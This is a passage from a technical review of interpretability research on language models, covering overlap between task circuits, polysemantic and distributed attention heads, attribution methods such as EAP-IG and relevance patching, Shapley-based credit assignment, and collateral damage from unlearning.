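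The component result looks more dramatic in the two Gemma models than it is. Each model has 234 components, and an example's circuit contains 24 of them. Nearly all of the 24 that EAP-IG chose were MLP blocks, and each model has only 26 of those. If all 24 were MLP blocks, any two tasks would share at least 22, and removing that many would almost certainly damage any task. Too few blocks also remain outside the circuit for a properly matched control. But the result doesn't depend on these models. The Llama and Qwen circuits contain many more heads, and their average gaps under EAP-IG were still only −0.6, 0.2 and 2.7 points.

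Part of the contrast between components and neurons may come from circuit size. In Gemma-2-2B, the average neuron circuit contains 2,242 of about 240,000 neurons, less than 1%, while a component circuit contains about 10% of the components. When Li and Subramani kept the top 30% of neurons for each example instead of the top 10%, the specificity gap under EAP-IG fell from 29.4 to 18.1 points.

Consistent reuse of components is also weak evidence that a model has learned the task. Li and Subramani tracked a smaller model, OLMo-2-1B, during training, and counted only components that appeared in the circuits for at least 95% of the examples. Reuse was highest in the first 32 billion tokens, at 44 to 67%, and later fell to 26% or less for the rest of the main training stage. For most of that stage, accuracy on addition, CopyColors and ARC was close to chance. So the same components recurred before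 the model could do these tasks, which is easier to explain if the components were general-purpose.

### Exceptions: addition and IOI

Addition comes closest to having components of its own. Li and Subramani divided each pair of circuits into a shared core and the parts exclusive to each task, counting only components that appeared in every example's circuit. Removing the shared core caused the largest drop in accuracy on every task except addition. Removing the components exclusive to addition eliminated 95% of the model's accuracy on addition and 25% of its accuracy on the other tasks. For each of the other five tasks, removing the exclusive components hurt other tasks at least as much as the task itself. A tree with the shared core as its trunk and one branch per task would therefore describe addition fairly well, but its other branches would be misleading.

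Unlike the other neuron circuits, the IOI circuit can be removed without changing accuracy on its own task. A test with sparse autoencoder features, which are learned directions in activation space, suggests why. In Gemma-2-2B, removing the 256 features that recurred across IOI examples left accuracy at 100%, but removing each example's own highest-scoring features lowered the log-probability of the right name by 12 to 20 nats (one nat is a factor of about 2.7 in probability). Li and Subramani conclude that the recurring features represent the sentence template, while the features that select the name differ from example to example.

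This weakens the case for defining a task's circuit by what recurs. A model might apply one procedure to every IOI sentence but represent each name with different features. A circuit containing only the recurring features would then leave out much of what produces the answer.

Apart from this, features behaved much like neurons. The average specificity gap in Gemma-2-2B was 28.3% of the model's original accuracy for features, 29.7% for neurons and −0.2% for components. Average reuse was 17.3% for features and 9.4% for neurons, and addition accounted for most of the difference. The feature circuits were about ten times smaller than the neuron circuits, which makes them easier to inspect, but they were not both as consistent as components and as specific as neurons. Li and Subramani ran this test on only one model.

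Even the list of shared components depends on the attribution method. EAP-IG and RelP circuits for the same task had an average Jaccard index of 0.23 at the component level, compared with 0.56 for EAP-IG circuits for two different tasks. Changing the method therefore changed the circuit more than changing the task did. The necessity scores also differed. RelP component circuits scored 0.11, which means they were only slightly more important than random sets of the same size. With RelP, some specificity remained in the Gemma models, with gaps of about 13 points, but almost none remained in the other three models.

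### What six tasks have in common

In Llama-3.2-3B, Li and Subramani found 17 components that belonged to the EAP-IG circuits of all six tasks. Fourteen were MLP blocks, half of all the blocks in the model, and three were attention heads. They recorded where the heads attended on 16 prompts from each task:

- Head 10 in layer 4 gives 76% of its attention to the marker at the start of the text. Researchers call such a head an attention sink, and usually take this pattern to mean that the head is contributing little.
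- Head 18 in layer 15 gives 74% of its attention to the body of the prompt, often to the words that matter for the task. It gives 34% to the digits in addition and 47% to the names in IOI.
- Head 21 in layer 9 divides its attention between the start marker and the body of the prompt, and favours the answer labels in multiple-choice questions.

These look like general-purpose roles, but the evidence is limited. An attention pattern shows where a head reads from, not what it writes, and the study didn't analyse the 14 MLP blocks. Li and Subramani suggest that these blocks store knowledge and convert tokens into a form that later layers can use. The two explanations of overlap can also be hard to separate. For example, head 18 in layer 15 has the role of finding the words that matter, which could be a step in a shared algorithm or a general-purpose operation that every task needs.

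Li and Subramani answer their own criticism by arguing that a lack of specificity is a defect only if tasks should have separate circuits. Training may instead favour operations that the model can reuse, which could help it generalise, for example by applying the same retrieval operation to a new kind of prompt. This is a good reason to study the shared core in its own right, but the core alone doesn't explain how the model does any single task. To explain how a model adds, we still need to know what it does for addition that it doesn't do for IOI.

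### Moving a head's state to another prompt

A more demanding test is to take a head's activation from one prompt and see whether it carries the same computation into another. Quirke (2026), in *Necessary, Decodable, and Reversible, Yet Not Transferable*, distinguishes four kinds of evidence about a head's role:

1. Necessity: removing the head damages the behaviour.
2. Decodability: a simple classifier can tell from the head's activation what the prompt asks for.
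3. Same-prompt repair: after the head has been removed, restoring its original activation repairs the damage.
4. Cross-prompt transfer: putting its activation into a different prompt makes the model perform the first prompt's computation.

Quirke tested heads in three models with 7 to 8 billion parameters on arithmetic, comparisons, properties of digits, dates and clock times. In one case that looked promising, removing five heads from Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct lowered the log-probability of the right answer by 1.875 nats on clock-time problems and by at most 0.486 on the other kinds of prompt. For the leading head, restoring its activation over the words of the prompt repaired 82% of the damage.

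Quirke then moved this head's activation from a problem that adds times into one that subtracts them. This raised the log-probability of the addition answer by 1.209 nats. The corresponding score rose even more, by 1.338, when the source prompt asked for the same computation as the target, so the activation was carrying general information about the prompt rather than an instruction to add.

Eight heads and groups of heads passed the first three tests, but none passed the fourth. Their activations had almost no effect, had an effect in the wrong direction, or did no better than the controls. The full test covered roughly eight of the 15 combinations of model and problem type.

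The heads may still carry transferable state despite these failures. To check the method, Quirke inserted an activation pattern already known to convey a task into prompts that left the task unclear, and the success rate rose from 27% to 80%. The same pattern had no effect when the prompt explicitly specified a different task, as prompts do in the main experiment. In one of three training runs of a small model trained for this check, the model developed a compact state that could override the prompt, and the method detected it. The other two runs produced no strong state of this kind, so they could not test the method.

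A head can also fail the transfer test even though it does the same work in both tasks. A mover head copies whatever it attends to, so when it attends to "Mary", its output represents Mary and not the act of copying. Moving that output into a prompt about colours would transfer the name but not the operation, and the head would fail. Merullo and colleagues instead changed where heads attended and let them compute new outputs from the new prompt, which is a better way to test for a shared operation. The transfer test is better suited to the claim that a head stores a choice, such as "add" or "subtract", that later components act on.

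### Side effects of editing and unlearning

Model editing alters selected weights to change a particular fact or behaviour. Li and Subramani warn that an edit may disturb every other task that uses the same weights. Their experiments are only indirect evidence for this, because setting a whole MLP block to zero is much cruder than an edit. They add that the warning applies less directly to methods that adjust particular directions in activation space.

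Unlearning has a similar problem. It changes a trained model to remove specified knowledge, called the forget set, while keeping the rest, called the retain set. Damage to the retain set is called collateral damage. Researchers had long suspected that this damage is worse when the two sets of knowledge share structure inside the network, but comparing existing models can't easily isolate this cause because the models also differ in other ways.

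*Entangled Representations Amplify Collateral Damage in Unlearning* (2026) describes a more direct test. The researchers trained six 254-million-parameter language models on English Wikipedia and varied how separate each model kept biology from everything else. They did this by changing the fraction of training steps that used selective gradient masking, a method that confines what a model learns from chosen data to a designated part of its weights. They then applied three standard unlearning methods to each model. For the same amount of forgetting, the models with the best separation had about four times less collateral damage under two of the methods and 1.3 times less under the third.

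The data and the unlearning methods stayed the same, so the result is good evidence that sharing causes some of the damage. The benefit was much smaller under the third method, which suggests that the choice of method also matters. The models are small, and the experiment concerns structure shared between two areas of knowledge rather than components shared by two measured circuits. It doesn't show that a Jaccard index would predict the damage from an edit.

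A linear model illustrates why damage spreads to related knowledge. Suppose the model predicts θ·x for an example x, and the researcher makes it forget an example f by taking one step that increases its squared error on f. If r is the current error on f and η is the step size, the weights change by an amount proportional to ηr·f. The prediction for any other example x therefore changes by an amount proportional to

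ηr (f·x)

An example perpendicular to f is unaffected, and one that points in nearly the same direction as f changes almost as much as f does. *Forgetting Has Neighbors* (2026) analyses linear and logistic regression and compares the unlearned model with one retrained from scratch without f. The unnecessary damage again falls mostly on examples aligned with f.

Language models show a similar pattern. Su (2026), in *PreUnlearn*, found that damage from unlearning weakened with distance from the forget set but still extended into other subjects. Su could partly predict this damage before unlearning, and the most useful predictors were measures that related the forget set to the knowledge being evaluated.

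An average over the whole retain set can hide this kind of damage, because the most affected examples are only a small part of the set. *Similarity-Aware Machine Unlearning* (2026) therefore separately evaluates retained examples that resemble the forgotten ones. It also proposes scoring each neuron's importance to the forget set and to the retain set, then preferentially changing neurons that matter much more to the forget set. This reduced collateral damage in all eleven experimental settings.

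## Attention heads that serve several computations

A circuit diagram shows an attention head as one node, but the head has two parts. The query-key (QK) part determines which positions the head reads from, and the value-output (OV) part determines what it writes into the residual stream. Two tasks can use the same OV part but rely on different features in the QK part to determine where the head attends, so saying that they share a head leaves open whether they share both computations or only one.

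### Choosing where to look and what to write

Let x_t be the residual-stream vector at position t. The head multiplies it by a query matrix W_Q, and multiplies the vector at each available position s by a key matrix W_K. The dot product of the two results is the attention score:

score(t, s) = (W_Q x_t) · (W_K x_s)

A function called softmax turns the scores into positive weights A(t, s) that sum to 1 over all positions s. The head then reads through a value matrix W_V and writes through an output matrix W_O:

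output(t) = Σ_s A(t, s) W_O W_V x_s

These formulas leave out a scaling constant and the way the model encodes distance. The score depends on both positions, but the product W_O W_V acts only on the vector at the position being read, so the OV part's output does not depend directly on what made the head attend there.

*HeadVis* (Luger, Kamath and colleagues, 2026) describes a tool for viewing what a head does across ordinary text, and applies it to Claude Haiku 3.5, a language model from Anthropic. One head in the model performs a loose version of induction on poetry. At the end of the word "gleam", it attends to the line break that followed "dream" earlier in the poem. The QK part matches the "ee" sound instead of a repeated word, but the OV part copies the line break, as an ordinary induction head would. Similarly, the mover heads that Merullo and colleagues studied copy in both tasks,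 but different earlier heads direct their attention in each.

Researchers can also patch a head's attention pattern and its OV contribution separately, as *Causal Localization of Evidence Effects in Transformers* (2026) does. In one condition, the pattern alone scored 0.35 for reproducing the effect, and the OV contribution alone scored 0.88. The OV contribution also did better in two of the other three conditions, and in the last one both had substantial effects. Moving a head's whole output between prompts, as Quirke (2026) did in *Ablation-Reversible Heads Don’t Transfer*, can't separate the effects of the two parts.

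### Heads with several roles

Head 4 in layer 1 of a four-layer transformer with attention heads but no MLP blocks is an early example of a head with several roles. Researchers studying how the model completes the documentation of a Python function noticed that this head acted as an induction head in one part of a prompt and attended roughly to the previous token in another part of the same prompt. They then classified about 5 million rows of attention weights from 5,000 prompts in the model's training distribution and found many other simple behaviours in the same head.

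*Interpreting Attention Layer Outputs* (2024) extended this kind of study to every head in GPT-2 Small. It described the heads by their sparse autoencoder features and estimated that at least 90% of them are polysemantic, based on human judgement of each head's ten most prominent features. 9% of the heads looked plausibly monosemantic (having a single role) and another 5% mostly so. The polysemantic share is 91% if the second group counts as polysemantic, and 86% if it doesn't.

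The estimate may be too low, because a head whose top ten features all fit together may have an unrelated role that appears only in lower-ranked features. It may also be too high, because features that look unrelated to a person may be instances of one operation. Two of the heads that Luger and colleagues examined show how hard this is to judge.

The first is an early-layer head that attends from one line break to the previous one, which earlier work had identified as helping to measure the width of a line of text. On ordinary text, the head also connects the pieces of years and long words. The model splits years such as 1776 into "1" and "776", and the head attends from the second piece to the first. It also connects "interpret" and "ability" in "interpretability". Luger and colleagues projected the head's queries, keys and outputs onto the few directions in which they vary most, and the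 three behaviours formed separate clusters in each projection.

The clusters are a reason for further tests, because activations can differ along directions that don't affect attention. A stronger test would be to find weights for three new heads, one per behaviour, that together reproduce the original head. Even a behaviour that seems obvious may have unexpected limits. In a fixed sentence where only the year changed, the head attended strongly only for 1000 to 1986, although the model splits every year up to 1999 in the same way.

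The second head was known for picking the right option in multiple-choice questions, but none of the examples that activate it most strongly are multiple-choice questions. It also operates when the model is about to give a sentiment label or continue a dialogue between two speakers, and different features are active in each case. Someone comparing lists of features would probably call the head polysemantic.

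Luger and colleagues suspect the head has only one role. Its OV part always copies what is stored at the attended position. Its QK part matches content the model has marked as relevant with a position where it is about to be needed. The feature for "correct answer" and the features for other kinds of relevant content are almost perpendicular in the residual stream, but the head's key matrix maps them close together, so they are nearly the same input to the rest of the head. When Luger and colleagues ran the same check on the line-width head's year features, the closest neighbours were all about years.

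They inspected only a handful of examples and are not fully convinced that the second head has a single role. But the comparison gives a better way to judge whether two inputs are related than whether their topics seem similar to a person. Two inputs use the same operation if the head's matrices map them to the same place and they lead to the same kind of output.

An attention head can have several roles without superposition because it can write along many directions. In GPT-2 Small, each head writes within a 64-dimensional subspace of the 768-dimensional residual stream. It could write information about years along one direction and line widths along another, and later components could tell them apart using that head's output alone. A neuron writes along a single direction, so later components need the outputs of other neurons to tell its different meanings apart. Luger and colleagues have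 not established whether their line-width head uses separate directions or whether later components need other heads to distinguish its roles.

*Sparse Attention Decomposition Applied to Circuit Tracing* (2024) argues that an attention head can encode each thing it attends to as a combination of a few of its internal directions. A single head with r directions could then use superposition to recognise more than r different subspaces.

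### Heads that mostly serve one task

Some studies find a clearer division of labour. In *K-MSHC*, Chowdhary, Chin and Chakrabarty (2025) looked for the heads that Google's Gemma-9B needs to tell right from wrong examples in three tasks: grammar, written sums and arithmetic word problems. They first found the layers whose removal reduced performance most, then searched those layers for a set of heads from which any ten would restore at least a quarter of the lost performance. They ran this search 20 times for each task.

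Few of the "super-heads", the heads that appeared in almost every run, were common to different tasks. With a loose threshold that included less consistently selected heads, the overlap between grammar and written sums was about 20%. With a stricter threshold, it fell to about 9%, and the overlap between written sums and word problems was about 10%. At the strictest threshold, there was little overlap between any of the tasks.

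This suggests that tasks share minor heads but not their most important ones, though the evidence has several weaknesses. Smaller sets overlap less by chance, and the comparison doesn't include the overlap expected by chance. Word problems had no dominant super-heads. Chowdhary and colleagues measured performance by how well a simple classifier could separate correct from incorrect examples using the model's final activations, not by whether the model gave the right answer. They also found that the selected heads varied from run to run, and suggest that each task may have several equivalent circuits.

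Heads specialise more clearly when the rules of a task divide it into separate parts, which the rules of most language tasks do not. *Transformers Linearly Represent Highly Structured World Models* (2026) examines a transformer on a grid puzzle with rows, columns and boxes. Individual heads handle particular regions. If a digit already appears in a column, the head responsible for that column lowers the score for placing the digit there again. Mean-ablating the head for columns 4 to 6 had an effect of 1.43 logits on its target and −0.17 on a control.

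### One computation across several heads

A network can also spread a single computation over several heads. Researchers trained a one-layer transformer with two heads and no MLP block on a task that shows how. The relevant inputs contain two signal tokens from 1 to 4, possibly the same one twice, followed by a 0. Each of the ten unordered pairs has a different correct output, which the model must give at the 0.

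The usual solution has four steps:

1. Each head ranks the signal tokens and attends almost entirely to the highest-ranked one present. Head 0 uses the order 2, 3, 4, 1, and head 1 uses the reverse, 1, 4, 3, 2.
2. Because the orders are reversed, the heads attend to different tokens whenever the pair contains two different tokens.
3. Attending to one token rules out any token ranked above it. If head 0 attends to 3, there is no 2 in the input.
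4. Each head raises the scores of all answers that are still possible, and the model adds the two heads' contributions.

Suppose the input contains 3 and 4. Head 0 attends to 3 and supports the answers for {3,1}, {3,3} and {3,4}. Head 1 attends to 4 and supports {4,2}, {4,3} and {4,4}, so only the answer for {3,4} gets support from both heads.

If the input contains 3 twice, both heads attend to 3. Head 0 again supports {3,1}, {3,3} and {3,4}. Head 1 has ruled out 1 and 4, so it supports {3,2} and {3,3}. Only {3,3} has support from both heads, so it wins. Without the elimination in step 3, both heads would support all four answers that contain a 3, and those answers would tie.

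Each head's OV part reads only one token, but its output also reflects something about the other token, because the QK part's choice of token carries information about what else is in the input. The researchers called this "OV-coherent" superposition, since the final token is always the same and the difficulty comes entirely from the tokens being read.

It is doubtful that this should be called superposition. A single head with at least four dimensions could solve the task by attending to both signal tokens equally and adding what it reads, so a model with two such heads is not performing more computations than it has heads. The researchers later accepted much of this criticism, but pointed out that two heads with only one dimension each could also solve the task perfectly, which is harder to explain without superposition. Models with larger heads also tended to use the two-head solution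 even when a simpler one existed.

There is also evidence of distributed attention in a four-layer language model with 67 million parameters, studied in *Interpreting Language Model Parameters* (Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues, 2026). The model's clearest previous token head, head 1 in layer 1, gives about 60% of its attention to the previous token, but several other heads in that layer also attend to recent tokens. Bushnaq and colleagues split the layer's query and key matrices into simple pieces, each of which could span all the heads. Removing one query piece sharply reduced attention to recent tokens in every head that had attended there strongly. Removing any other query piece made no visible difference to this behaviour.

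The same query piece also works with a second key piece, which is active on punctuation, line breaks and some common words. Together they make some heads attend to nearby boundaries in the text and others to distant ones. Head 1 in layer 1 therefore takes part in two computations, both of which also use other heads. Bushnaq and colleagues found weak evidence that the OV parts of these heads read from different subspaces, so several heads may attend to the same earlier token to collect different information from it.

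The previous-token behaviour is not yet a confirmed case of superposition across heads, because it is already visible in individual heads. Luger and colleagues are looking for a behaviour that is hard to interpret in any one head and becomes clear only when several are viewed together. They say they know of no confirmed case in a real large language model.

### Independent factors, shared heads

In models trained on natural language, it is hard to tell whether a head that researchers can't interpret has several roles, does part of a larger computation, or only looks confusing because they have divided the model wrongly. *When Is an Attention Head a Computational Unit?*, a 2026 ICML paper, avoids this problem by training transformers on sequences whose ideal computation is known in advance.

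The sequences come from factored processes. Suppose each symbol combines a letter from one machine with a digit from another, and neither machine affects the other. These two machines are the factors. Each moves between a few internal states that the model can't observe. To predict the next symbol well, the model must keep a running estimate of each machine's state and update the two estimates independently.

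*Transformers learn factored representations* (Shai, Amdahl-Culleton and colleagues, 2026) compares two ways to store these estimates. A model could keep one probability for every combination of states, which for five machines of three states each requires 3⁵ − 1 = 242 independent numbers. Or it could keep a separate estimate for each machine, which requires only 5 × 2 = 10. Shai and colleagues found that transformers learn the second representation and place the factors in orthogonal (mutually perpendicular) subspaces of the residual stream. This representation loses some predictive accuracy unless the factors are independent given what the model has seen.

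Attention can then bring in evidence from earlier positions. *Constrained Belief Updates Explain Geometric Structures in Transformer Representations* (Piotrowski, Riechers and colleagues, 2025) reports that transformers trained on similar processes carry out a parallel and partial form of Bayesian inference, the standard method for revising probabilities given new evidence.

*When Is an Attention Head a Computational Unit?* finds that each factor need not have its own heads, even though the factors are independent and occupy separate subspaces. Later layers receive only the sum of the heads' outputs, so correct prediction determines the total that the heads write into each factor's subspace, but not how much each head contributes.

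A small example with two heads and two factors, X and Y, shows how much freedom this allows. Suppose that the correct update for X gives a weight of 0.8 to the previous position and 0.2 to the one before it, and that the correct update for Y gives 0.5 to each. A head has one attention pattern, which applies to everything it reads. But its OV part can write different amounts into the two subspaces, and we can call these amounts its gains. At least three arrangements produce the right updates:

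| Arrangement | Head 1 attention | Head 2 attention | Gains for X (heads 1, 2) | Gains for Y (heads 1, 2) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One factor per head | 0.8, 0.2 | 0.5, 0.5 | 1, 0 | 0, 1 |
| One position per head | 1, 0 | 0, 1 | 0.8, 0.2 | 0.5, 0.5 |
| Mixed | 0.9, 0.1 | 0.4, 0.6 | 0.8, 0.2 | 0.2, 0.8 |

In the mixed arrangement, the weight that X receives from the previous position is 0.8 × 0.9 + 0.2 × 0.4 = 0.8, and the weight for Y is 0.2 × 0.9 + 0.8 × 0.4 = 0.5. Both values are correct, but neither head's attention pattern exactly matches the pattern needed for either factor.

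The paper introduces *effective subspace attention* to recover what stays the same across such arrangements. It is a scalar quantity that combines the heads' attention patterns with what their OV parts carry into a given subspace. In a case as simple as this one, we can write it for factor k and earlier position s as

E_k(s) = Σ_h g_{h,k} A_h(s)

where A_h(s) is the attention that head h gives to position s and g_{h,k} is its gain for factor k. All three arrangements have E_X = (0.8, 0.2) and E_Y = (0.5, 0.5).

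The three models would make identical predictions, but the usual measures of sharing differ between them. In the first arrangement, the circuits for X and Y have no heads in common, so their Jaccard index is 0. In the other two, both circuits contain both heads, so the index is 1. Ablating head 1 removes all of the update for X and none of the update for Y in the first arrangement, but 80% of the update for X and half of the update for Y in the second. A nested grouping of the subspaces would have two separate branches in all three arrangements, while a nested grouping of the heads would have them only in the first.

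In the trained transformers, heads sometimes specialised in one factor, sometimes combined with others to update one factor, and sometimes contributed to several factors at once. The arrangement depended on the number of heads, how training unfolded, and the spectrum (the set of eigenvalues) of the transition matrix of the process that generated the sequences. These eigenvalues determine, among other things, how quickly old observations stop being informative.

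The toy example suggests why the first and last of these matter. If X and Y needed the same weights on earlier positions, one head could update both. If a third factor needed weights of 0.3 and 0.7, the two heads could no longer specialise in one factor each. But the second arrangement would still work, with gains of 0.3 and 0.7 for the new factor.

Whether a head ends up dedicated or shared may depend on the course of training as much as on the structure of the task. *Specialization of softmax attention heads* (Sagitova, Duranthon and Zdeborová, 2026) analyses a simplified mathematical model of how heads learn. In this model, the heads are unspecialised at first, then align one after another with different signals in the data. In real transformers, many heads remain redundant.

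Effective subspace attention is easiest to apply when the researcher already knows which subspaces matter, as in these synthetic sequences. In a language model, the researcher would first have to find them. Still, the result weakens the common inference that two computations depend on each other if their circuits overlap heavily.

### Heads with the right attention pattern

Researchers often identify a head's role from its attention pattern, which is easy to record but can be misleading. In a text about a trip to Zambia, one head in Claude Haiku 3.5 attends from "Ivory", in "Ivory Coast", to an unrelated "a". It does so because an earlier head wrote information about Zambia at that position, and the later head attends from the names of places that don't fit the text to information about places that do. When Luger and colleagues replaced "Ivory Coast" with "Zambia", attention to the "a" fell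 from 0.87 to 0.08.

*Pattern Selectivity is Not Task-Causal Structure* (Xu, 2026) systematically tested whether attention patterns identify the heads that a task depends on. It used three models with about a billion active parameters: Pythia 1B, OLMo 1B and OLMoE 1B-7B, which activates only some of its MLP "experts" for each token. The four tasks were IOI, completing a range of years with a later year (greater-than), continuing a series such as the days of the week, and recalling which of two people lives in which city. For each task, Xu selected groups of heads with a particular attention pattern, mean-ablated them, and compared the damage with the damage from ablating random heads in the same layers.

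For each case, the table gives the kind of head that Xu identified as most important and the change in accuracy, in percentage points, after removing it. "Task heads" are heads selected by the attention pattern expected for that task.

| Task | Pythia 1B | OLMo 1B | OLMoE 1B-7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| IOI | previous token heads, −82 | S-inhibition heads, −32 | name movers, −18 |
| Greater-than | task heads, −69 | task heads, −1 | previous token heads, −6 |
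| Series | task heads, −38 | task heads, −81 | previous token heads, −58 |
| People and cities | task heads after filtering, −16 | previous token heads, −32 | previous token heads, −38 |

Some of these entries are less informative than they look. Removing random heads from the same layers as the selected heads lowered OLMo's score on the series task by 58 points, because all five selected heads were in the first layer, where almost any removal is destructive. Xu's conclusion that no two of the twelve combinations have the same main kind of head with a comparable effect is a little too strong. OLMo and OLMoE both rely on previous token heads to match people with cities, and removing those heads lowers their scores by similar amounts.

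In Pythia 1B, the attention patterns of candidate name movers do not reflect their importance. The strongest candidate attends to the indirect object about 20 times as strongly as to the subject, as expected from the original IOI circuit. Yet removing the top five candidates raised accuracy by 7 points. Xu classes them as correlates, meaning that they attend to the right name without causing the answer.

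A second experiment complicates this label. Removing Pythia's S-inhibition heads alone lowered accuracy by 33 points, but removing them together with the name movers lowered it by 53 and made the model score the wrong name slightly higher than the right one. The name movers seem to matter when other heads are missing. Removing one group at a time can miss heads that back each other up.

Heads with the expected attention pattern can also reduce a model's accuracy. In the task about people and cities, removing the five selected heads from Pythia raised its accuracy from 49% to 86%, and removing any one of them also raised it. Four of the five attend mainly to the first token, and Xu suggests that what they write from there interferes with the task. *Causal Head Gating* describes a way to look for such heads without choosing an attention pattern in advance. The method learns an adjustable switch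 for every head and uses the result to classify the head as facilitating, interfering or irrelevant for a given task.

Xu found that excluding heads of this type recovered a useful set in Pythia, but the same filter failed in OLMo, where all five selected heads attend mainly to the first token. Removing three of them individually lowered performance by 6, 10 and 17 points. Head 8 in layer 12, whose removal caused the 10-point drop, is also in OLMo's induction circuit and among the leading candidates for both IOI and greater-than. Its attention patterns suggest at least four roles, but the individual ablation confirms only one. In greater-than, removing it along with four other candidates barely changed accuracy but reduced the model's preference for correct years by about 2 logits.

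Xu tested only one trained copy of each model, so the pattern could change with a different training run. Xu also reports that GPT-2 Small prefers the right name in only 57% of IOI sentences, while Wang and colleagues found 99.3% with very similar sentences. This gap is unexplained. GPT-2 Small was not one of the three models in the main comparison, but such a large gap suggests that the setups differ, which needs checking before anyone relies on the comparison with the original IOI circuit.

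## Dividing credit among components that overlap or replace each other

In Xu's experiments, removing Pythia 1B's S-inhibition heads and candidate name movers together lowered IOI accuracy about twice as much as expected from removing each group separately. Most attribution methods can't capture this interaction because they assign a single number to each component or edge.

### Exact patching and cheaper estimates

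To write activation patching as a formula, let z be the output of component u on the clean prompt, z′ its output on the corrupted prompt, and M the quantity of interest, such as the logit difference. Then

exact score(u) = M(clean run with z replaced by z′) − M(clean run)

A component that supports the right answer gets a negative score, because M falls without it. Scoring edges with separate runs takes even more compute than scoring components. In *Have Faith in Faithfulness*, Hanna, Pezzelle and Belinkov (2024) count 32,491 edges in GPT-2 Small, so scoring them all on 1,000 sentences takes about 32 million passes.

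Edge attribution patching (EAP) applies the earlier gradient approximation to edges. For an edge from u to v,

EAP score(u→v) = (z′ − z) · g_v

where g_v is the gradient of M with respect to the input of v on the clean prompt. This takes two forward passes and one backward pass per pair of prompts, however many edges the model has.

The gradient can be zero even when a component matters. Suppose M = min(x, 1), where x is 2 on the clean prompt and 0 on the corrupted one. Patching x lowers M from 1 to 0, so the exact score is −1. But M is flat around x = 2, so the gradient there and the EAP score are both 0.

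Hanna and colleagues introduced EAP-IG to deal with this, by averaging the gradient over m inputs between the two prompts:

EAP-IG score(u→v) = (z′ − z) · (1/m) Σₖ g_v(k/m), for k = 1 to m

Here g_v(k/m) is the gradient when the model runs on a blend of the two prompts' token vectors, with a share k/m from the clean prompt. With m = 5, the example has a gradient of 1 at x = 0.4 and 0.8, and a gradient of 0 at 1.2, 1.6 and 2. The average is 0.4, which gives a score of −0.8. More steps bring the score closer to −1. Hanna and colleagues use m = 5, which makes the method up to five times slower than EAP.

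On each of six tasks in GPT-2 Small, EAP-IG scores had a correlation above 0.8 with exact patching, and EAP scores had a lower one. On subject–verb agreement, EAP's circuits failed completely until they had 1,000 edges. The other methods avoided this by giving a high score to the edge from the input to the first MLP block, an edge the behaviour depends on.

Exact scores did not always lead to the best circuit either. On IOI, circuits built from exact scores recovered more than 80% of the model's performance, while EAP and EAP-IG circuits based on the logit difference levelled off at about 60%. But on a task that involved naming a category (such as "gems" for diamonds), a version of EAP-IG fully recovered the model's performance with 2,000 edges, and circuits built from exact scores did worse. An exact score gives the exact effect of changing one edge while the rest of the model is intact,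 but testing a circuit involves changing thousands of edges together.

Jafari, Eberle and colleagues (2025), in *RelP*, took a different approach to unreliable gradients. Their method, relevance patching, costs the same as EAP but replaces the gradient with a coefficient ρ:

RelP score(u) = (z′ − z) · ρ_u

The coefficient comes from layer-wise relevance propagation, a modified backward pass. It treats some quantities as fixed, including attention weights, the layer normalisation scale, and the factor by which a nonlinear function multiplies its input. In the example, min(x, 1) turns 2 into 1, so the factor is 1/2 and the score is −2 × 1/2 = −1, which is correct.

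For the MLP blocks of GPT-2 Large on 100 pairs of IOI prompts, relevance patching had a correlation of 0.956 with exact patching, compared with 0.006 for ordinary attribution patching. However, because relevance patching holds attention weights fixed, it gives no credit to a component that only changes where a later head attends. The S-inhibition heads in the IOI circuit affect the name movers in this way.

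### Direct effects, total effects and edges

Patching a whole component measures its total effect, because every later component can respond to the change. The direct effect counts only what the component adds to the output when all other components are kept at their usual values. In *The Hydra Effect*, McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023) found that early attention layers in a 7-billion-parameter language model had large total effects but almost no direct effect. In the last layers, only the direct effect was substantial, because few components come after them.

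A total effect also combines everything that a component does for its different consumers. The input of each consumer is a sum that includes z, so the gradient with respect to z is the sum of the gradients at the consumers' inputs. Therefore

gradient score of u = sum of the EAP scores of all edges leaving u

Suppose a shared component raises M by 0.6 through one consumer and lowers it by 0.6 through another. Its two edges have scores of −0.6 and +0.6, but its own score is 0, so a researcher who ranks components would discard it. Under exact patching, the edge scores don't always add up to the component's score, because the two consumers may interact.

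Edge scores can also distinguish tasks that use the same component. In Hanna and colleagues' comparison, the circuits for every pair of tasks had a Jaccard index of at least 0.25 for components, but often only 0.05 to 0.15 for edges. Part of this difference is due to chance, since a model has far more edges than components. They recommend publishing edge scores with circuits so that comparisons can give more weight to the most important edges.

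### When two components replace or need each other

Adding up credit is already difficult with two components, A and B. Let v(S) be the model's performance when only the components in S are intact, and suppose v(none) = 0 and v(AB) = 1. If either component is enough, v(A) = v(B) = 1, as in a logical OR. If both are necessary, v(A) = v(B) = 0, as in a logical AND. In an additive case, each contributes a half whether or not the other is intact.

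Removing A from the intact pair lowers v by v(AB) − v(B). This difference is 0 in the OR case, so neither component gets credit for a behaviour that the two produce. In the AND case the difference is 1 for each component, so the scores add up to 2 when there is only 1 to share.

The Shapley value always adds up correctly. Lloyd Shapley introduced it in 1953 to divide the winnings of a cooperative game. It adds the components one at a time, in every possible order, and gives each component its average contribution at the moment it joins. For two components,

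Shapley(A) = ½ [v(A) − v(none)] + ½ [v(AB) − v(B)]

This is 1/2 in both cases. The credit now has the right total, but the score no longer says whether A is replaceable or indispensable. The interaction term recovers the difference:

interaction = v(AB) − v(A) − v(B) + v(none)

| Case | v(A), v(B) | Removing A from the pair | Restoring A alone | Shapley value of A | Interaction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
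| Either is enough (OR) | 1, 1 | 0 | 1 | 1/2 | −1 |
| Both needed (AND) | 0, 0 | 1 | 0 | 1/2 | +1 |
| Additive | 1/2, 1/2 | 1/2 | 1/2 | 1/2 | 0 |

With two components, the Shapley value of each is the average of its removal and restoration scores, and the interaction between them is the removal score minus the restoration score. A researcher who has measured both scores can therefore calculate the Shapley value and the interaction without further runs.

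Chen, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Circuit Completeness in Language Models*, built an OR case and an AND case into a one-layer transformer. Two heads each output 1, and their sum x passes through min(x, 1) for OR or max(x − 1, 0) for AND. EAP found both heads in the AND case and neither in the OR case. ACDC found only one head in the OR case, and the search order determined which. Removing the first head it tested did not change the output, but removing the second as well would have, so ACDC kept the second.

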